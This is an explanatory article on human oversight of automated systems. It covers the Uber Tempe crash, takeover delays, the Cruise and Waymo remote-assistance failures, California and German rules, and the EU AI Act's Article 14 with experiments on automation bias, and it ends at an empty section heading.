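In the Collins taxiing tests, an automatic monitor intervened when the network failed. Developers of driverless cars gave much of this job to a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software fails. Some companies have since removed the safety driver and rely on remote assistants, who work in an office and answer requests from cars with nobody at the wheel. Both arrangements have failed on public roads.

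### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a driving system that Uber had added. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed this sequence from the car's records:

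| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
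| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

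Radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her less than half a second later. But the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new, stationary object. The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

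The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's definition of an emergency included any situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity). In such cases the car delayed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would make it brake violently when there was no danger. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was expected to take over, but no sound told the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Braking at 0.71 g from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores the time brakes need to build up force.

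The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking from the factory, which could have served as an independent backup. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving and left the safety driver to do that work. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

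### What the operator was doing

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and street lights lit the place where Herzberg was crossing. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. This figure is cautious because a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. Judged by distance, the operator had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

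A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. She had looked there for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from her phone showed a television programme streaming throughout the trip. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers later said the programme was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone.

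The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor assessment of risk, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate means of keeping them attentive. It traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of testing.

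Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew from two people to one. Previously, one employee had watched the road while the other made notes about the system. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

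### Complacency and the ironies of automation

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails. It differs from automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's output despite contrary evidence, because a complacent operator may never look at the evidence. The NTSB cites examples from air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. In all these settings, operators become more likely to miss a failure as the system becomes more reliable.

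Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants 35 years before the Tempe crash. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate, including watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Uber's operators similarly had to record unusual events on a tablet, which also took their eyes off the road.

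Taking over is the other task that designers leave to the operator, and automation makes it harder. Skills decline without practice, yet a takeover usually happens when something has gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A safety driver has a few seconds to do the same. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

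For failures that develop within a few seconds, Bainbridge insists on a reliable automatic response "whatever the investment needed". If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process. By that standard, Uber's worst decision was to rely on a person to respond in the final second before a collision.

### How long a takeover takes

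Researchers have measured takeovers in hundreds of experiments. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) define takeover time as the interval between a request to take over and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. The 520 results they cite from earlier experiments averaged 2.72 seconds, with individual means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, each company's average was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

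The 520 results come from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators, which *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined. People took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away. They were quicker in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers also tend to use the time they are given. The longest mean takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

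Designing for the average driver would leave many people too little time, because the distribution of response times has a long tail of slow responses. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in dense traffic with no other task took an average of 3.52 seconds to respond (standard deviation 1.17). A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need almost 5.9 seconds. The Uber car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so even an alert at that moment would have come too late for such a driver.

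Warning drivers earlier helps only up to a point. Drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm, and Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes get worse when drivers get far more time than they need. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. This approach still needs testing, and it depends on the software recognising trouble several seconds ahead. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car had 12 feet left to travel, which was too late for anyone to react.

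### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. Newsday reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she'd had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had made a crash inevitable by sending her out without a second employee.

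In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the pattern the defence described, in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Elish develops the idea from two older accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument showed them the water level directly, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong, but newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected after ice blocked its airspeed sensors, and the crew lost control. Under the American certification rules that Elish discusses, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified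 time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can formally count as having failed.

In Tempe, too, responsibility quickly shifted towards the operator. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver could face charges. The NTSB's preliminary report on the software and the disabled braking came out two months after the crash.

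The Tempe operator only partly fits Elish's description. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on false information, whereas she could have seen the road and had working brakes and instructions to keep watching. She chose to look at a phone. But Uber had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly, with no partner and little supervision, and had switched off the equipment most likely to compensate for a lapse. The NTSB's list of causes reflects this shared responsibility much better than the criminal case does.

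### Removing the driver

One response to the handover problem is to eliminate handovers. Elish reports that Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, decided it could not reasonably solve the problem and changed its approach. The companies argue that every moment in which safety depends on a quick human response is a weak point, so a car that needs fewer interventions can be safer.

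Crash data support the claim that driverless cars can be safe. In 2025, Waymo's researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

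The count includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. This matters because other drivers often run into automated cars from behind, as they did in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. Elish suggests that automated cars may help to cause such collisions by driving in ways that other people don't expect, so counting only at-fault crashes could make these cars look safer than they are.

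Waymo's comparison covers the whole service, including its remote staff, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from fewer interventions. Crash rates also leave out other harms, such as a stopped car delaying a fire engine.

The remaining staff may do either of two jobs. A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a data link, and any delay in the picture adds to the driver's reaction time. At 45 mph, the car travels 33 feet during a half-second delay. A remote assistant answers a question or confirms a plan while the car's software continues to steer and brake. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes Waymo's "fleet response" agents as doing the assistant's job. They receive live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*.

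With remote assistance, a person doesn't have to react within two seconds, because the car normally just waits if the answer is late. But the car must detect when it needs help, and it must be able to wait without causing harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car failed to detect that it needed help, and in December 2025, Waymo cars in the city blocked traffic while they waited.

### Cruise: a second movement after the stop

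On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. According to prosecutors, the car ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024). She survived with serious injuries.

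Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because it clears the lane. The Cruise car pulled over because its software had misread the accident. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop.

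Cruise had a remote assistance team, but the car didn't wait for its approval. Fortune (2024) reports that the car had already labelled the accident a side collision and begun to pull over, and an internal investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw. Even at 5 mph, a car covers 20 feet in less than three seconds, so an assistant who had seen everything would have had about as much time to respond as an average takeover takes.

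Factory emergency stops avoid this danger because they last until a person resets them. A similar rule for any car that may have hit a person would have kept the Cruise car still. But some cars would then block a lane after harmless bumps until an assistant had checked the cameras.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. According to a company statement reposted by TipRanks, one reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. In September 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). That November it accepted a $500,000 criminal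 fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution.

Regulators depended on Cruise to tell them what its car had done. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, interviewed 88 employees and contractors about what the company had told regulators. According to Cruise's summary, staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging for officials at the 3 October briefings but didn't mention the dragging aloud, and the evidence did not establish that they meant to mislead anyone there. Smith (2024) points out that General Motors was also the firm's client and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. In the criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false written report, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

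### Waymo: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many of them stopped in the street. Some blocked other Waymo cars, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so someone may have to free stranded cars in a particular order.

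Waymo, quoted by Stanford CIS, says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. The outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. The power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, so the assistants' video link may have been poor when it was most needed.

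Waymo apologised at a later hearing before San Francisco's supervisors, according to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA. It acknowledged that the surge had also delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach the company. City officials objected that moving stalled cars was not the city's job and took emergency crews away from their own work. Waymo agreed that the arrangement relied on them too heavily.

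Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. But the two are hard to separate, because the rule that made cars request confirmation was part of the design. Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) reports that Waymo had set its confirmation procedures during early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale.

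### How many assistants a fleet needs

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. The average number of busy assistants equals the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose every request takes 30 seconds:

| | Ordinary hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from each car | One an hour | One every two minutes |
| Requests from the fleet | 1,000 an hour | 30,000 an hour |
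| Assistants busy on average | About 8 | 250 |

A company needs more assistants than the average load requires, because requests arrive unevenly. By a standard queueing formula for random arrivals and calls of varying length, about three-quarters of requests would wait in an ordinary hour with nine assistants, and the average wait over all requests would be 34 seconds. With twelve assistants, fewer than a fifth would wait, and the average would fall to about 1.4 seconds.

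During the power cut, however, those twelve assistants could answer only 24 requests a minute, while the fleet needed 500. Waiting cars don't make new requests, so the queue would stop growing once nearly the whole fleet had joined it. At any moment, about 36 cars would be driving, 12 would be getting an answer, and some 950 would be standing still, each for about 40 minutes. Doubling the staff to 24 would still leave more than 900 cars waiting.

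Companies are unlikely to keep 250 assistants on duty for a rare power cut, so the practical remedy is to reduce the number of questions. One assistant could confirm for a whole district that the lights are out, although a mistake would then affect every car there. Waymo chose to give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed "more decisively".

Removing these questions may well be safer than leaving cars stranded at junctions. But each question the company removes leaves a decision that no person checks, and the Cruise car pulled over without hesitation. A falling number of interventions can mean that the cars drive better or only that they request help less often. To tell the difference, a company could record what each car would have done without help and compare this with the assistant's answer. If assistants almost never overrule the cars at dark traffic lights, the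 confirmation mostly adds delay.

### Rules for remote staff and whole fleets

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The provisions on emergencies took effect on 1 July. Companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can issue an electronic order that closes an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave (The Robot Report). Companies must also give responders access to a manual override in the car and a way to talk to the company's remote staff (Particle News).

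The rules treat remote driving and remote assistance as separate jobs and set licensing and training requirements for remote staff. Companies must report any of their cars that become immobilised. The police can issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and Inside Global Tech reports that the company has 72 hours to respond. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, though a public tally of violations might have some effect.

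An order to clear an area works only on cars that can still move. A car waiting for a confirmation at a dark traffic light can't leave until an assistant answers or its software lets it proceed alone, so the two-minute rule depends on the remote-assistant capacity that ran out in December 2025. After that failure, Koopman and Missy Cummings argued that companies should face additional permit requirements above a certain fleet size. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the new rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, operating area or speed when public safety requires it. The DMV could use that power to make a company show that it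 has enough staff for a citywide failure before it adds cars.

Germany has regulated remote supervision since 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. Every driverless vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres it proposes but doesn't have to watch it continuously. If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the Act requires the vehicle to stop by itself in the safest place it can reach and switch on its hazard lights. In a citywide network failure, this should keep most cars out of the middle of junctions, but the companies operating them would still have to send people to collect them. A separate regulation, in force since December 2025, covers remote driving.

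## The European Union's human oversight rule

The Californian and German rules for remote staff cover one kind of machine. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, sets a single oversight rule for every AI system it classes as high-risk, from face recognition to software that ranks job applicants. Many of these systems harm people through wrong decisions, which a reviewer may have hours or days to correct, so noticing a mistake matters more than reacting quickly.

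An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for either of two reasons. It may have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which puts the system on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

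### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the oversight rule as of July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The rule is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore supplements those requirements and can't replace them, much as an emergency stop in a factory supplements the machine guards.

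Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A lock that holds back every rejection until a manager has opened the file is a built-in measure. An instruction to check low scores carefully costs the provider far less, but a busy manager may not follow it. One of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, leans towards built-in measures. It states that systems should, where appropriate, have operational constraints that they cannot override.

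The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

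Disregarding, overriding and reversing are different actions. A recruiter disregards a score by judging the applicant without it, overrides it by interviewing someone the system ranked too low, and reverses it by withdrawing a rejection that has already been sent.

Awareness of automation bias is much harder to test than a stop function, which inspectors can check with methods that factories have used for decades. A reviewer who is aware of the bias may still defer to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the clause requires only awareness and puts the duty on providers, which does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Article 14 also requires providers only to *enable* people to stay aware of the bias and to stop or override the system, so a provider whose override button works has met that part of the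 rule even if nobody ever presses it.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

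The protection depends on the word "separately". Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 100 of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only about 10. But if half of each reviewer's mistakes involve the same 50 look-alikes, both will confirm those 50 and about 3 others. This is a common-cause failure, like a faulty sensor disabling both the controller and the safety trip that rely on it. Letting one reviewer see the other's verdict would make their mistakes overlap more.

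The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under European or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who search recorded material still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. They must also obtain authorisation from a court or a similar authority within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence.

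### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It can otherwise organise its own staff as it likes.

The requirements for "authority" and "support" are the hardest to meet. A manager whose bonus depends on filling posts within two weeks may have permission to overrule a hiring system but little practical freedom to do so. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A chart doesn't show that anyone on it has had training or has time to look at the system's outputs.

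Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is short for a hiring system, because if a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the logs might already have been deleted.

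The remaining duties are to inform the people affected. Before using a high-risk system on workers in the workplace, an employer must inform them and their representatives. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them it is using the system.

### The evidence for an interview-scoring system

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes a hiring system that is useful for testing these clauses. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100. A hiring manager then decides whom to invite. Poor sound is known to cause transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score.

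The framework assigns oversight at three levels. The hiring manager checks individual applicants using a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician compares scores across groups of applicants over time, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is unfair. Filling in the framework's template for this case showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

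The Act doesn't prescribe a particular set of documents for proving that oversight works. An employer and its provider could reasonably assemble the following:

| Duty | What it means here | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Managers know that poor audio lowers scores | Error rates by audio quality and first language; managers' results on a test about them |
| Automation bias | Managers rate some applicants before seeing the score | Results of a trial with deliberately wrong scores |
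| Interpret | Managers know that a score of 62 is not a 62 per cent chance of doing the job well | Managers' written explanations of sample scores |
| Disregard, override, reverse | Managers can invite a low scorer or withdraw a rejection | Log of overrides with reasons; a timed exercise in reinstating an applicant |
| Stop | Stopping the scorer also holds back all unsent rejections | Record of a drill |
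| Competent, supported overseers | Named managers have enough hours for the work | Signed assignments, training records, hours allotted per interview |
| Monitor and keep logs | The technician compares groups every month | The monthly reports, the logs, and messages to the provider |
| Inform people | Applicants and staff know about the scorer | Dated notices |

Stopping the scorer can leave this system in an unsafe state. If another program keeps sending automatic rejections to everyone without a score, applicants are worse off than before. Reversal also has a time limit, because reinstating an applicant achieves nothing once someone else has the job.

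A reader may learn more from the hours allotted for review than from the rest of the file. If 400 people each record a 15-minute interview, watching them all takes 100 hours. A manager with 10 hours can watch 40, so the employer has to decide which ones. A sensible choice would be the interviews with audio warnings plus a random sample of the others.

A log of overrides is poor evidence by itself. If managers overrule 2 per cent of scores, the system may be excellent, or the managers may be approving whatever they see. The trial with wrong scores can distinguish between these explanations. If the employer plants 50 wrong scores among ordinary ones and the managers catch 30, their detection rate is 60 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. The employer should also count how many correct scores the managers overturned, since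 a manager who overturns every score will catch every error.

### Later dates and narrower scope

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the oversight rule before it applied. The rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as the interview scorer, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under Annex I. The law firm Cooley gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The legislators cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

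A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change in the design ends this exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The recital that explains the exemption contains no test for whether retraining a network counts as a significant change.

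The amendments also move machinery out of the Act's direct scope. Oversight of a factory robot with a learned safety component will come under the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Civil aviation already had a similar arrangement, in which aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements.

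The Act also used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee it for any individual. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent and trained, so an employer can't use the weaker general duty to excuse an untrained reviewer.

### The draft standard on human oversight

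Article 14 contains no figures, and providers look to technical standards for the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard is intended mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

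The draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN publishes its contents list. Several headings correspond to problems in machine safety. One clause covers the "reaction timeframe", and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. These two clauses suggest that providers will have to compare how fast a person can respond with how fast harm occurs, as plant engineers do with process safety time. Another clause covers overload and conflict.

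The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, such as a manager auditing last month's rejections; intervention after an alert, such as a manager responding to an audio warning; and continuous monitoring, such as a manager watching every interview. It sets separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output, and for moving the system to a safe state. It also limits the residual risk that providers may leave for deployers' measures to address. For remote biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed matches and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent of each other.

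The draft appears to go beyond the Act on automation bias, because it has a clause on testing for the bias as well as one on awareness of it. Both clauses fit on a single page, so the instructions for such tests can't be very detailed. The contents list doesn't show whether any clause sets a pass mark.

A company doesn't have to follow a harmonised standard, but it gains a legal advantage if it does. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* states that once the Official Journal of the European Union lists a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities would then have to prove that the system does not comply. Before a standard is listed, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act.

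A draft gives no such presumption. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the first AI standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026. The presumption for high-risk systems is also limited to the section of the Act that contains Article 14. Article 26 is in another section, so an employer that buys a conforming interview-scoring system still has to show that its own managers are competent and have enough time.

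CEN and CENELEC (2025) shortened their procedure to make the standards available by the end of 2026. If national members approve a draft at the comment stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and hold the comments for the next version. Even serious criticism of the oversight draft could therefore go unaddressed in the first edition. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for a more open process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Openness matters particularly for oversight because the drafting committee will largely decide what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

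### Whether a reviewer improves the result

The rule is based on the premise that a person watching a high-risk system makes it safer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested a closely related idea in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

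Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they were right 90 per cent of the time. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they were right only 69 per cent of the time. The hotel experiment is worrying for Article 14 because the AI did better without a human reviewer.

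Some arithmetic shows how a competent reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right a share *a* of the time. The reviewer corrects a share *h* of its wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of its right ones. The share of right decisions after review is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

and review helps only if (1 − a)h is greater than af. Take a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and overturns 10 per cent of right decisions. With a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, review raises accuracy to 81 per cent. With one that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers it to 87 per cent, because there are now nine right decisions to spoil for each wrong one to correct.

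The experiments in the meta-analysis used systems from 2023 or earlier. AI has improved greatly since then, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. But Article 14 aims to reduce harm, not to raise average accuracy. If wrongly rejecting an applicant does five times as much harm as wrongly inviting one, a reviewer who reinstates some rejected applicants may be worth having even if total errors rise. Employers can also send reviewers the cases in which the system is weak. If the scorer is right about only 60 per cent of interviews with poor audio, the reviewer in the example would raise that to 78 per cent. This favours having reviewers intervene after an alert over requiring them to check every case, provided that the alerts identify the right cases.

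### Recent experiments on automation bias

Experiments on hiring suggest that real reviewers often don't judge independently of the machine, as the reviewer in this arithmetic does. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) gave AI recommendations to 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness. The study also found a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation, which an override button does not provide.

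In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races with matched CVs. Without AI, or with an unbiased simulated AI, participants chose all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand raised participants' chance of choosing candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes by 13 per cent. This preparation had a small effect compared with the AI's influence.

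Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. One group saw correct diagnostic advice from a chatbot. The other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and its average score was 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the first group. The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

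*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) makes that comparison for reasoning puzzles. In experiments with 1,372 people, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback did not remove the effect. With these effects, the assistant raises average accuracy if it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. A deployer could therefore see its staff's work improve overall while they made errors they would have avoided without the assistant.

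Article 14 also relies on tools that help people interpret the output, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people explanations or the AI's confidence. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not reduce the harm from incorrect advice in a personnel-selection task. Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output may work better, although it gives up much of the time the system was meant to save.

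### Green's objection and the Dagstuhl conditions

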